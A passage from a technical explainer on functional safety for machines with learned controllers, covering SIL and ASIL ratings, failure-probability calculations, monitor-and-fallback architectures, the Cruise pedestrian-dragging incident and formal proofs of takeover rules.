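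Both limits fall at the weakest end of SIL 1, which is a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in the hourly column and a risk reduction of 10 in the other. In another episode, Kenexis describes how claiming too much for an ordinary control loop makes it a SIL 1 safety controller. A learned controller without a rating therefore gets less credit than the lowest SIL, however well it performs in service.

### How frequent demands change the scale

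The truck example shows when PFD stops being usable and PFH is needed instead. With the parts chosen earlier, the truck's chain has a dangerous failure rate *λ* of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in 761 years. Suppose that technicians test the chain once a year and that only a test or a collision reveals a fault. A failed chain then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, and the PFD is *λT*/2 = 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, where *T* is the interval between tests.

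Multiplying the PFD by the demand rate *D* works only if demands are rare. If demands arrive at random and the truck goes for repair after a collision, the accident rate for any *D* is

*λ* × [1 − (1 − e^(−*DT*)) / (*DT*)].

For small *DT* this reduces to *D* × *λT*/2, the low-demand formula. For large *DT* it approaches *λ*, which is the PFH.

| Demands on the truck's chain | PFD times demand rate: one accident in | Full formula: one accident in |
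|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 years | 15,200 years | 15,700 years |
| 1 a year | 1,520 years | 2,070 years |
| 10 a year | 152 years | 846 years |
| 500 a year | 3 years | 763 years |

The change of scale lowers the truck's grade, because a PFD of 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ is in the SIL 3 band but a PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ is only in the SIL 2 band. It also raises the required grade. The operator tolerates one collision in 200 years. With one demand every ten years, close to the lowest rate that the floor permits, the chain has to reduce the risk by a factor of 20, which is SIL 1. With 500 demands a year, it needs a PFH of at most 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is SIL 2. An error-prone learned driver therefore raises the requirement from SIL 1 to SIL 2 and lowers what the hardware achieves from SIL 3 to SIL 2, although the shutdown layer is unchanged.

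IEC allows process engineers to use the hourly table even for a function that works on demand, but they may not then use the demand rate or the test interval to determine the SIL. This is consistent with the last row above, where a faulty function is almost always called on long before a technician inspects it.

This PFH includes only failures caused by broken parts. A monitor with no broken parts can still miss a hazard, for instance if the laser beam passes under a load that overhangs the aisle, and such misses become more frequent as demands do. Morikawa and Matsubara take a formula for this from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety-related sensors. The probability *P* of an acceptable output must satisfy *P* > 1 − *L*/*D*, where *L* is the permitted PFH and *D* is the demand rate per hour. They propose the formula for learned components, but it applies to any monitor.

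At 500 demands a year, the truck's target allows the monitor to miss at most one demand in 100,000, even if its hardware never fails. If the learned driver caused 5,000 demands a year, the limit would be one in a million. A builder can measure how often parts fail, but it is much harder to show that a scanner overlooks only one obstacle in a million.

### Splitting an ASIL

ISO 26262 lets designers divide one safety requirement between two elements, a step it calls ASIL decomposition. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself. Morikawa and Matsubara know of no other accepted way to lower a component's ASIL once the hazard analysis is complete. For an ASIL D requirement, the standard permits three splits:

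| Split | What it would mean for a monitored controller |
|---|---|
| D + QM | The monitor and its safe action meet ASIL D; the learned controller has no safety rating |
| C + A | One side meets ASIL C and the other ASIL A, so the learned controller needs at least ASIL A |
| B + B | Both sides meet ASIL B |

If QM counts as 0 and ASILs A to D count as 1 to 4, the two parts of each ASIL D split add up to 4. Similarly, a note in the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 allows a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system together to satisfy a SIL 3 requirement. Their minimum risk reductions, 100 and 10, can be multiplied to reach the SIL 3 minimum of 1,000 only if the two systems fail independently.

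In automotive systems, the usual approach is the D + QM split, which assigns ASIL D to the monitor and QM, meaning no ASIL, to the learned controller. The other splits allow a lower ASIL for the monitor but require one for the learned controller, and engineers do not know how to produce the evidence about the controller's development that this requires.

Yang and Wang (2025) overlook this requirement in *Taming Silent Failures*. They propose pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B, and a verified mechanism for reaching a safe state. They call this ASIL decomposition. But if the monitor is rated ASIL B, the AI component must also meet ASIL B, and they describe that component as hard to verify. The pair can support only an ASIL B requirement if the AI component stays at QM. If the component met ASIL D on its own, the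 rating would not require the monitor.

The obvious fix is to develop the monitor and the safe-state mechanism to ASIL D. This is conceivable because the monitor is small, using less than 0.1% of the processor time of the network it monitors and less than a megabyte of memory. Yang and Wang generate its code from a formal-logic rule that requires any pedestrian within 30 metres to appear in the network's output with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

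In a driving simulator, the monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed the requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. Missing two of 31 corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 15, but with so few failures the true factor could easily be below 10.

A higher rating would not solve the problem behind the two misses. In both, the network labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The monitor's rule applies only to objects that the network has classified as pedestrians, so the error that created the danger also prevented the rule from being applied. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the network must never label a true pedestrian as a statue. The true labels are available in a simulator, but a car in traffic would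 need another source of information to apply that rule.

Independence is also the weak point of *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026), which applies decomposition inside a single network. Separate branches process data from different sensors, such as cameras and laser scanners, and feed a shared transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If one sensor fails, the others should keep the car's picture of the road usable. This redundancy is useful when a camera breaks, but an ASIL split also requires independence, and a fault in the shared part could corrupt the contribution of every branch. The paper leaves the verification of independence to future work.

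### The aviation version

Aviation designers divide design assurance levels (DAL, with A the highest) in a similar way. ASTM F3269, an ASTM International standard revised in 2021, describes runtime assurance for aircraft functions too complex to certify by the normal route. According to the analysis by Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), the monitor, switch and fallback that wrap the complex function need a higher level than the function itself.

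For conventional software, designers can give the monitor DAL A and the complex function DAL C. With a backup instead of a monitor, existing guidance allows the main function to have DAL A and the backup DAL C, and Fenn and colleagues consider reversing this when the main function is learned. If the wrapper needs DAL A, they find that current practice sets three conditions:

- The learned function must meet at least DAL C.
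- The wrapper must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

Partitioning and isolation may satisfy the last condition, but Fenn and colleagues doubt whether anyone can satisfy the other two for a learned function. The first condition is stricter than D + QM in a car, where the learned controller needs no safety rating. Designers may also claim the reduction from A to C only once, so if they have already lowered the function's level because of protection elsewhere in the aircraft, they cannot lower it again because of the monitor.

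The required ratings also depend on where the boundary around the learned function is drawn. Perception software usually cleans and rescales sensor data before the network receives them. If the monitor used the same prepared data, the preparation software would need to meet the monitor's level. For example, if the truck's scanner data were filtered on the learned driver's computer before reaching the monitor, the filter would have to meet SIL 2, and so would everything on that computer that could disturb it.

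A subtler problem is that the monitor can depend on evidence produced at a lower assurance level than its own. Suppose developers find that a vision network performs poorly in low light and set the monitor to switch to the fallback at dusk. The threshold for "dusk" is now part of a DAL A monitor, but it comes from tests the developers ran while building a DAL C function. Fenn and colleagues note that the usual economic case for this design assumes a monitor far cheaper to build and assure than the function it checks, and they doubt that this holds for learned functions.

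### Practitioners who object to the split

Some engineers dislike the arrangement even where the rules permit it. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed two academic researchers and eight people from five companies. The companies work in telecommunications, car manufacturing, automated driving, industrial cameras and machine learning for connected devices. A developer of sensor and perception functions complained that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor" and said that the model and monitor should provide safety together. The quotation comes from one person, but Heyn and colleagues report the underlying concern as a finding.

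This objection to the formal rating fails because D + QM permits this transfer, and IEC 61508 permits an unrated control system under the conditions above. For example, if a press has a good light curtain, using an ordinary controller with no SIL does not make the press unsafe.

The practical complaints are harder to dismiss. One interviewee, who develops and tests automated driving functions, pointed out that cars have little computing power to spare for monitors, and had found that checking the network's detections a second time lowers the share of real objects that the system reports. A functional safety manager described the extra work of protecting memory and communication when rated and unrated software share a system.

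Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which could make the monitor lighter, faster and less restrictive. Under ISO 26262, this suggests splitting an ASIL D requirement into C + A or B + B, so the learned controller would need its own ASIL. Five of the interviewees said that the safety standards their companies use give no suitable guidance for developing such models. For now, a builder can set strict requirements for a learned controller's training data and performance without claiming a rating for it. The monitor would then have to intervene less often, so it would have fewer chances to miss a case where it should.

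IEC 61508 requires the controller's dangerous failure modes to be determined, but four interviewees said they could see only their networks' inputs and outputs, and one blamed a supplier who would not reveal the details. A builder in this position can still describe failures at the output, using guidewords that Fenn and colleagues list from an existing method of software hazard analysis: a command may be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. For the truck, the builder can foresee a late brake command, or a speed command of 3 metres per second instead of 1, without any knowledge of the network. The list shows which wrong commands the shutdown layer must be able to handle, but the builder still has to find out from trials how often they will occur.

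## Hardware failure rates and safe states in the shutdown path

A part of the shutdown layer can break without anyone noticing until the next demand. Engineers calculate how likely this is from the rate of dangerous failures and the time it takes to find them. The calculation covers random hardware failures and assumes the machine has a safe state that the hardware can reach.

### One channel and two

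Suppose a relay cuts the power to a machine that faces less than one demand a year. The relay's dangerous failure rate *λ* is 10⁻⁶ per hour, and technicians test it once a year, so the test interval *T* is 8,760 hours. As with the truck's chain, a failure stays hidden for half a year on average, so the average probability that the relay is broken when a demand arrives is

PFD ≈ *λT*/2 = 4.4 × 10⁻³,

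which is in the SIL 2 band.

The designers could add a second relay in series, so that either one can cut the power. Squaring the PFD of one relay gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, but this is too low if technicians test both relays on the same day. The chance that each relay is broken then peaks at the same time, just before the next test. Averaging the probability that both are broken over the interval between tests gives *λ*²*T*²/3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ (The 61508 Association, *Reliability*, 2023).

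This figure still treats the relays as independent. Engineers use *β* for the share of a relay's dangerous failures that disable the other relay as well, for instance when an overheated cabinet damages both. The formula for two channels then becomes

PFD ≈ ((1 − *β*)*λT*)²/3 + *βλT*/2.

With *β* = 0.1, the first term is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The total of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ is in the SIL 3 band, and about 95% of it comes from common causes. The second relay reduces the probability of failure on demand by a factor of about 10, whereas a fully independent one would have reduced it by a factor of 171. A third relay would hardly help, because this model assumes that a common cause disables all of them.

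If demands are frequent, as with the warehouse truck, the relevant measure is the pair's hourly failure rate. The Association's general formula, with a term added for common-cause failures, gives ((1 − *β*)*λ*)²*T* + *βλ*, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That rate is just inside the SIL 2 band, although the PFD of the same pair is in the SIL 3 band.

### Where β comes from

Operators rarely have enough failure records to measure *β*. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest values of 11% for pressure safety valves, 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for gas detectors and 20% for fire dampers. The industry's data handbook had given 5 to 7%, depending on the equipment. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures in certain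 equipment groups.

These figures are for valves, dampers and sensors, so they do not carry over directly to a pair of relays. But the effect of a similar error in *β* is easy to calculate:

| *β* | Independent failures | Common causes | PFD of the two relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.10 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.12 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
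| 0.20 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

Above about 22%, the pair would drop to SIL 2.

The designer of a new machine has no such records and usually sets *β* with a checklist. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes one by Humphreys, in which an analyst grades a design from A to E on eight factors. The analyst adds up the points for the grades and divides the total by 51,000 to get *β*, which ranges from 0.001 for a design with the best grade on every factor to 0.3 for one with the worst. Because common causes account for nearly all of a redundant shutdown path's PFD, the PFD depends heavily on these grades.

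The failure rate is also uncertain. The 61508 Association warns that conditions at the installation site can easily change a rate by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the single relay failed at three times its data-sheet rate, its PFD would be 1.3 × 10⁻², which is only SIL 1.

### Diagnostics and proof tests

Automatic self-tests detect some failures long before the yearly test does. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) defines diagnostic coverage as the share of the dangerous failure rate that these self-tests detect. This measures detection of faults in the equipment, not of hazards around it, so a scanner with 99% diagnostic coverage may still fail to detect a thin table leg.

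The safety controller could check after every switch-off that the single relay's contact has opened. Suppose these checks find 90% of dangerous failures and a repair takes a day. Undetected failures then contribute 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ to the PFD, and the repair time contributes 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, the same as for two relays without self-tests. If the machine stands still during the repair, the repair time contributes nothing.

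A self-test helps only if the machine reacts to the result before the next demand. At 500 demands a year, the truck's brake has to act about every 17 hours. A test that runs every second and stops the truck when it finds a fault is easily fast enough, but a weekly test would usually find the fault too late.

A proof test is a periodic inspection, usually by hand, that should reveal the failures the self-tests miss, but it often misses some too. Suppose the yearly test of the single relay, again without self-tests, finds only 90% of dangerous failures, and the relay stays in service for 10 years. The other 10% accumulate over those 10 years, and the average PFD rises from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to 8.3 × 10⁻³. The failures the test misses account for slightly more than half of the higher figure.

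Proof tests miss some failures, however often technicians run them. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, give the example of a fire detector in the wrong place, which responds to test smoke but not to a fire elsewhere in the room. They add a separate probability for such failures to the PFD. A proof test would also miss the error with the scanner that a technician mounted 40 centimetres too high if the test target were at the scanner's own height.

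Technicians can also discover a common-cause failure in half the time if they test the two relays six months apart and, whenever they find a fault in one, test the other. Under the Association's formula, this halves the common-cause contribution from 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ without new hardware.

### An emergency stop, part by part

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) quotes the figures for a complete shutdown chain from an application example by Siemens, where all four of the paper's authors work. In the example, a worker presses an emergency-stop button, a safety controller evaluates the signal, and two contactors (heavy-duty relays) disconnect the motors.

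| Part | Equipment | PFH by ISO 13849-1 | PFH by IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The totals correspond to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years and one in about 9,200 years. The chain meets the highest machinery grade in both standards, PL e and SIL 3.

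The button has two channels, and the input module compares their signals, which gives a diagnostic coverage of at least 99%. The controller checks that both contactors respond, so it can detect a welded contact before the second contactor also fails. The calculation under IEC 62061 assumes a common-cause failure factor *β* of 0.1. ISO 13849-1 instead requires the design to score at least 65 points on a checklist of measures against common-cause failures.

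The evaluation electronics account for 68% of the total under ISO 13849-1, while the contactors account for 59% under IEC 62061. An engineer looking for the weakest part of the chain would therefore get a different answer from each standard, although the grade is the same under both.

Contactors wear out through use, so engineers calculate their failure rate from the number of switching cycles they survive. A learned controller that causes more stops therefore raises that rate. If the controller caused ten times as many stops as the calculation assumed, and the contactors' PFH rose in proportion, the total PFH calculated under IEC 62061 would increase from 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ to about 7.8 × 10⁻⁸. That is still within SIL 3, but close to its upper limit of 10⁻⁷.

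### Why the figures do not transfer to the robot

Ding and colleagues built a similar chain around a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, carrying small cubes between two stations. The 3 by 1.5 metre workspace has a light curtain across its one open side. When somebody breaks the beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop message by radio. Software on the robot receives it and commands the walking controller to stand still.

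The Siemens figures apply to particular devices, so even the button and the safety controller would need a new calculation for the parts in this cell. The contactors in the last row of the table are a larger problem. They are rated for cutting power, but a walking humanoid falls over without power, so the robot has no contactors. It relies instead on the radio link, an ordinary onboard computer and its own balancing software. Nobody has established a PFH for this combination, which is one of the three terms in the chain, so the total cannot be calculated.

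Machinery standards largely assume that machines are fail-passive, meaning they are safe once they have no power. A humanoid robot's safe state is instead an upright stance that its balancing software must actively maintain. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. Stopping faster is not always safer, because an abrupt halt can make the robot fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before stopping.

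In tests of radio connection failure, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials, which covered four types of interruption three times each. This is encouraging, but 12 successes cannot exclude, with 95% confidence, a failure probability as high as 22%, which is more than SIL 1 allows.

The stop takes 0.3 to 1 second, the largest part of the reaction time. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds, but this appears to assume that a radio message arrives within the measured 39 milliseconds. The safety protocol allows up to 192 milliseconds without a message before it forces a stop. With that value, the longest times for each stage add up to 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 25 centimetres in the extra time, so the light curtain would have to be that much farther away.

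### A computer shared with the learned controller

The robot's onboard computer receives the stop messages and also runs the balancing software. Other builders create a similar arrangement when they put a monitor on the learned controller's computer to save space or money. If one fault in that computer both creates a demand and disables the monitor, the accident rate is the rate of that fault, because there is no separate probability of monitor failure to reduce it.

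For the truck, the operator can tolerate 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, of which the scanner, safety controller and brake already account for 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the builder moved the monitor onto the learned driver's computer, faults that disable both would have to stay below 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 270 years, which is a hard target to meet with an ordinary computer without self-tests.

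The learned driver's software must not be able to overwrite the monitor's program or the size of its zone. A hypervisor, such as the one on Nesti and colleagues' rover, can give each program its own memory and have the processor block access to the rest. Cameras and accelerators often write to memory without going through the processor cores, so the hypervisor has to restrict them as well.

A large network can slow the monitor down even when the monitor has its own core, because cores usually share a cache and a connection to main memory, and the network constantly loads its weights. This delay adds to the truck's reaction time. The builder has to limit the network's memory traffic and determine the monitor's longest running time with the network at full load.

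No hypervisor can protect the monitor from a fault in the power supply or the clock signal. On the truck, a complete loss of power is harmless because springs close the brake. A brief voltage dip could be worse if it disrupted both programs but left the brake magnet on. A common remedy is a separate watchdog circuit, with its own clock, that cuts the current to the magnet unless the monitor sends the right signal at regular intervals.

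Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, fired electromagnetic pulses at a plug-in accelerator chip that runs neural networks. At the most sensitive spots, a single pulse cut a network's accuracy below 5% in 18 to 31% of trials. The network kept giving wrong answers until someone reloaded it. Pulses had the same effect while the chip was idle, so checking the network only when it loads is not enough. Other pulses made the chip hang until someone power-cycled it.

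These percentages show which checks would work, but they do not give a failure rate for a truck in a warehouse, because Kučerák and colleagues aimed strong pulses at spots they knew to be sensitive. A watchdog catches a chip that hangs, but not a corrupted network that gives wrong answers on time. To catch the corrupted network, Kučerák and colleagues propose periodically running a reference image with a known answer. If the truck ran this check once a minute, it could travel 120 metres at full speed with a corrupted network.

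A monitor that does not use the accelerator can handle an accelerator fault like any other demand. If the monitor also runs on the accelerator, the same fault may disable it when it is needed.

A hypervisor that keeps the two programs apart becomes part of the shutdown layer, so on the truck it would need a systematic capability of SIL 2. Running the monitor on a separate processor avoids most of the work of showing that the programs don't interfere with each other through memory or timing inside the chip. The builder still has to examine whatever the two processors share, such as a power supply, a data cable or a cooling fan.

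### When stopping is not enough

The truck's safe state needs no power, sensors or software once the springs have closed the brake. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so Auto GCAS falls back on a manoeuvre. A car can stand still without power, but other vehicles may hit it if it stops in a traffic lane, so designers may prefer a fallback that pulls over. Pulling over can itself injure somebody, as happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 with a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

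Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision detection subsystem that, depending on the type of collision, either kept the car where it was or had it pull over out of traffic. One evening, a human driver in the next lane struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and steered slightly to the right, but still hit her before stopping. The subsystem then classified the impact as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over.

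The pedestrian survived, but she was still under the car and it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement between Cruise and the US road safety regulator. The car reached 7 miles per hour before its final stop, according to the California motor vehicle department's account in a California Public Utilities Commission record.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated the cause, found that the car had accurately detected and tracked the pedestrian, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors among the causes: the car failed to detect her location, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and misjudged its own position. The two accounts are consistent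 if the tracking worked before the impact and failed afterwards, which seems likely but is not explicit in either.

Nothing in the recall report suggests that any hardware had failed. The car had already reached a safe state, and a decision by working software took it out of that state. The hardware calculation would have given the same PFH before and after this crash.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), an earlier filing on the same defect, estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, this is between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would fall in the SIL 2 or SIL 1 band if it were a hardware failure rate. The estimate comes from Cruise's own simulations and driving data, and its tenfold range makes it only a rough guide to the risk.

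Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving software and fixed them with an update that it claims would have kept the car stationary. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. Cruise's first two crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and it later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

Machinery standards forbid a machine to restart by itself after an emergency stop, a rule that would have prevented the second movement. In Ding and colleagues' robot cell, somebody has to clear the cause of the stop and confirm a reset. A robotaxi could follow the same rule after any contact with a person and stay where it is until a human operator has checked the scene. It would sometimes block a road or an ambulance, but the decision to move would not depend on the car's own estimate of what is underneath it.

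The Cruise pullover also fits poorly into the usual way of setting a SIL. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) separates functions that prevent a hazardous event from those that limit the harm afterwards, and finds that research has concentrated on prevention. A PFD measures how often a function fails to act when needed. The pullover acted as commanded and made the injuries worse, so engineers would need a separate limit on how often it may act wrongly.

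### A fallback that has to keep working

If a machine has no passive safe state, the fallback becomes part of the safety function. The fallback and its sensors, computer, motors and power supply each need their own failure rate and systematic capability.

The choice of safe state determines which failures count as dangerous. On the truck, a broken power cable closes the brake, so engineers can leave that failure out of the PFH. On a humanoid, they must include it because the robot falls when the cable breaks. Suppliers sort failures into safe and dangerous by assuming a particular safe state, so their failure data for a contactor or a power supply can be correct for one machine and misleading for the other.

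An emergency stop acts once, but an aircraft's fallback controller must keep working from takeover until landing. Suppose its dangerous failure rate *λ* is 10⁻⁵ per hour, a flight lasts 4 hours, and the aircraft lands half an hour after takeover. If the crew tests the controller before every flight, the test interval *T* is 4 hours, and the average probability that the controller has already failed at takeover is *λT*/2, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. The probability that it fails during the landing is another 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the crew tests it only once a year and the aircraft is powered all year, the probability that it has already failed at takeover rises to 4.4 × 10⁻². In both cases, the controller is much more likely to have failed before takeover than to fail during the landing.

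Black-Box Simplex does not require a verified fallback, because its monitor checks each plan before storing it. But the machine still has to carry out the stored plan, so the hardware that does this needs the full safety integrity rating.

For the humanoid, Ding and colleagues suggest limiting walking speed to what the balancing software can recover from, keeping demands rare, and physically protecting people from the robot if it falls. If people stay out of its reach, cutting the power with contactors becomes acceptable again. The robot would then work behind a barrier like a conventional industrial robot, which removes much of the reason for building a humanoid.

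### Spurious trips

Adding redundant circuits to guard against dangerous failures usually increases false stops. If each of two relay circuits falsely cuts the power once in 10 years, and either one can stop the machine, the machine will stop falsely about once in 5 years. If there are three circuits and two must agree before the power is cut, a single faulty circuit cannot stop the machine.

The extra circuit slightly weakens the protection. With *λ* = 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests and *β* = 0.1 as before, The 61508 Association's formulas give a PFD of 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ for two circuits. Lundteigen and Rausand's method doubles the common-cause part for this arrangement and gives about 9.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is barely within SIL 3.

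On a machine with a learned controller, most spurious trips will probably come from cautious monitoring rather than broken parts. Extra sweeps to confirm each object would avoid some of the truck's false stops but lengthen its reaction time. A shorter timeout on the humanoid's radio link likewise makes real stops faster but lets a few lost messages halt the robot. Ding and colleagues have not yet measured how often this happens.

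A false stop can itself be dangerous. A truck that brakes hard may throw its load or be hit by the truck behind it, and a humanoid robot may fall. In process plants, startup and shutdown are among the most hazardous phases of operation, so every unnecessary shutdown adds risk.

Frequent false stops also give people a reason to disable the monitor. A warehouse worker who has to reset a truck 20 times in a shift may tape over the scanner's fault lamp, ask a technician to shrink the zone, or find the key that bypasses it. If the monitor is off for 1% of operating time, its PFD is at least about 10⁻². Two relays with a calculated PFD of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ would then offer SIL 1 protection instead of SIL 3. On the truck, about 5 of the 500 demands each year would arrive while the monitor was off, although its hardware should fail only once in 761 years.

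Lundteigen and Rausand's method adds planned downtime, such as testing and maintenance, to the PFD. An operator could add bypassed hours in the same way if the safety controller records every bypass and someone reviews the records.

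## Formal proof of the switching rule and the fallback

The hardware calculation assumes that the monitor intervenes at the right moment. If the programmer who wrote the truck's takeover rule had forgotten the 0.3 seconds before the brakes take hold, every truck in the series would brake 0.6 metres too late, and no test of relays or springs would find the error. A formal proof, a chain of logical steps that a computer program can check, can rule out such mistakes. It shows that in every state where the monitor lets the learned controller act, the fallback can still keep the machine safe. The proof does not depend on how the network works, so it holds whatever errors the network contains.

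### The proof obligations

Designers have to establish four things, which Bansal and colleagues state as assumptions in their paper on Synergistic Simplex:

1. The check is sound. If the monitor's program accepts an action, that action really meets the safety condition. The program may also reject some safe actions, which causes spurious trips but no accidents.
2. There is an invariant set, a set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the machine never leaves while the fallback is in charge. The recoverable set is the largest one, but a smaller one will do.
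3. The machine starts inside this set.
4. The operating conditions behind the check and the set hold throughout. On the truck, for instance, the brakes must reach the deceleration that the designers assumed.

Safety then follows by induction, as it did for the recoverable set. The machine starts inside the set, and in every cycle either an accepted action or the fallback's action keeps it there.

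The step for accepted actions needs a safety condition that requires the truck to still be able to stop afterwards. Bansal and colleagues prove that every action their system carries out satisfies the safety constraints, but they assume a return to the invariant set only for the fallback's action. If a constraint ruled out only a collision in the next 0.1 seconds, the truck could pass the check in a state that is safe but not recoverable.

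### Theorem proving with KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems, models that combine a computer's step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes the prover's rule for a control loop that may repeat any number of times. The user has to show that the invariant holds at the start, that each round of the loop preserves it, and that it implies safety. This is the induction above, except that a round also includes the motion between two decisions.

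A companion method, ModelPlex, turns the proved control rule into a formula that a monitor can evaluate. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates it with a toy vehicle that can change its velocity *v* instantly. The vehicle must keep its position *p* above zero, and its controller runs at least every *T* seconds. The proved rule is *p* + *Tv* > 0. The monitor applies this test to each new velocity and checks that the controller has restarted the clock and has not altered the recorded position. If the vehicle is 0.15 metres from a wall at position zero and *T* is 0.1 seconds, the monitor accepts any speed towards the wall below 1.5 metres per second.

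Their main model has two cars in one lane. The following car travels at speed *v* and can count on braking at *m* or more, while the car ahead travels at speed *u* and may brake at up to *M*. If the follower proposes an acceleration *a* and will still be moving at its next decision, the gap between the bumpers must exceed

*v*²/(2*m*) − *u*²/(2*M*) + (1 + *a*/*m*)(*vT* + *aT*²/2).

The first two terms give the difference between the cars' stopping distances, and the last accounts for the distance the follower may travel and the speed it may gain before it can react. For example, let both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with *m* = 6, *M* = 8 and half a second between decisions. The follower may hold its speed if the gap is more than 34 metres and accelerate at 2 metres per second squared if the gap is more than 39 metres. Otherwise the fallback brakes, which is enough to avoid a collision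 from any gap above 19 metres.

The proof holds for all parameter values within the stated limits and for a trip of any length, even if reaction time and braking force vary during the trip. It needs equations of motion, limits on what the other car can do, and an invariant, which an engineer often has to supply. The hard part is the arithmetic. KeYmaera X reduces everything to statements about real numbers, which a computer can always decide in principle, but the effort can grow doubly exponentially with the logical complexity of the statement. Adding lanes, steering and more cars therefore soon makes a proof much harder. Platzer lists faster methods for nonlinear arithmetic as an important future challenge.

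Translating the formula into a program can also introduce errors, because the formula uses exact real numbers and processors round them. Platzer describes VeriPhy, a tool that generates the monitor's machine code from the verified model, with a proof for each translation step.

The same formula can show that a network is unsafe before anyone uses it. Prebet and colleagues trained a network to drive in a simulator and searched for inputs that made it break the rule. The search took 3.6 hours, and the inputs it found led to 538 crashes in the simulator's default setting.

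### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes every state that a machine could reach from given starting states within a time limit and checks whether any of them is unsafe. A monitor can run it during operation, as the car monitor described earlier does, or engineers can use it at design time to verify the monitor.

van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, do the latter for monitors that receive ambiguous sensor readings. In their example, a car is on a dry road, on ice or off the road, and its sensor cannot distinguish the last two. After the readings "dry, icy", the probability that the car has left the road is 10%. After "dry, icy, icy" it is 59%. A monitor that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is therefore correct for a threshold of 25% and sequences of up to three readings. Their method searches for a missed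 alarm by converting the question into one about the probability of reaching a target state. If no such sequence exists, the monitor misses nothing in the model.

The method needs the complete model with all its probabilities, a risk threshold and a maximum sequence length. The problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The prototype handled models with thousands of states and proved monitors correct on 10²² sequences. These models are still small. Dividing the truck's speed, distance and load into 100 steps each would already produce a model with a million states.

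This kind of proof also covers only detection. In the example, the alarm means the car has probably already left the road. To verify a takeover rule, the designers would have to label every unrecoverable state as dangerous, which requires a separate analysis of the fallback.

Engineers cannot replace the monitor with reachability analysis of the learned driver. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider this analysis impractical for the networks in autonomous vehicles because the range of possible inputs is too large.

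### Barrier certificates

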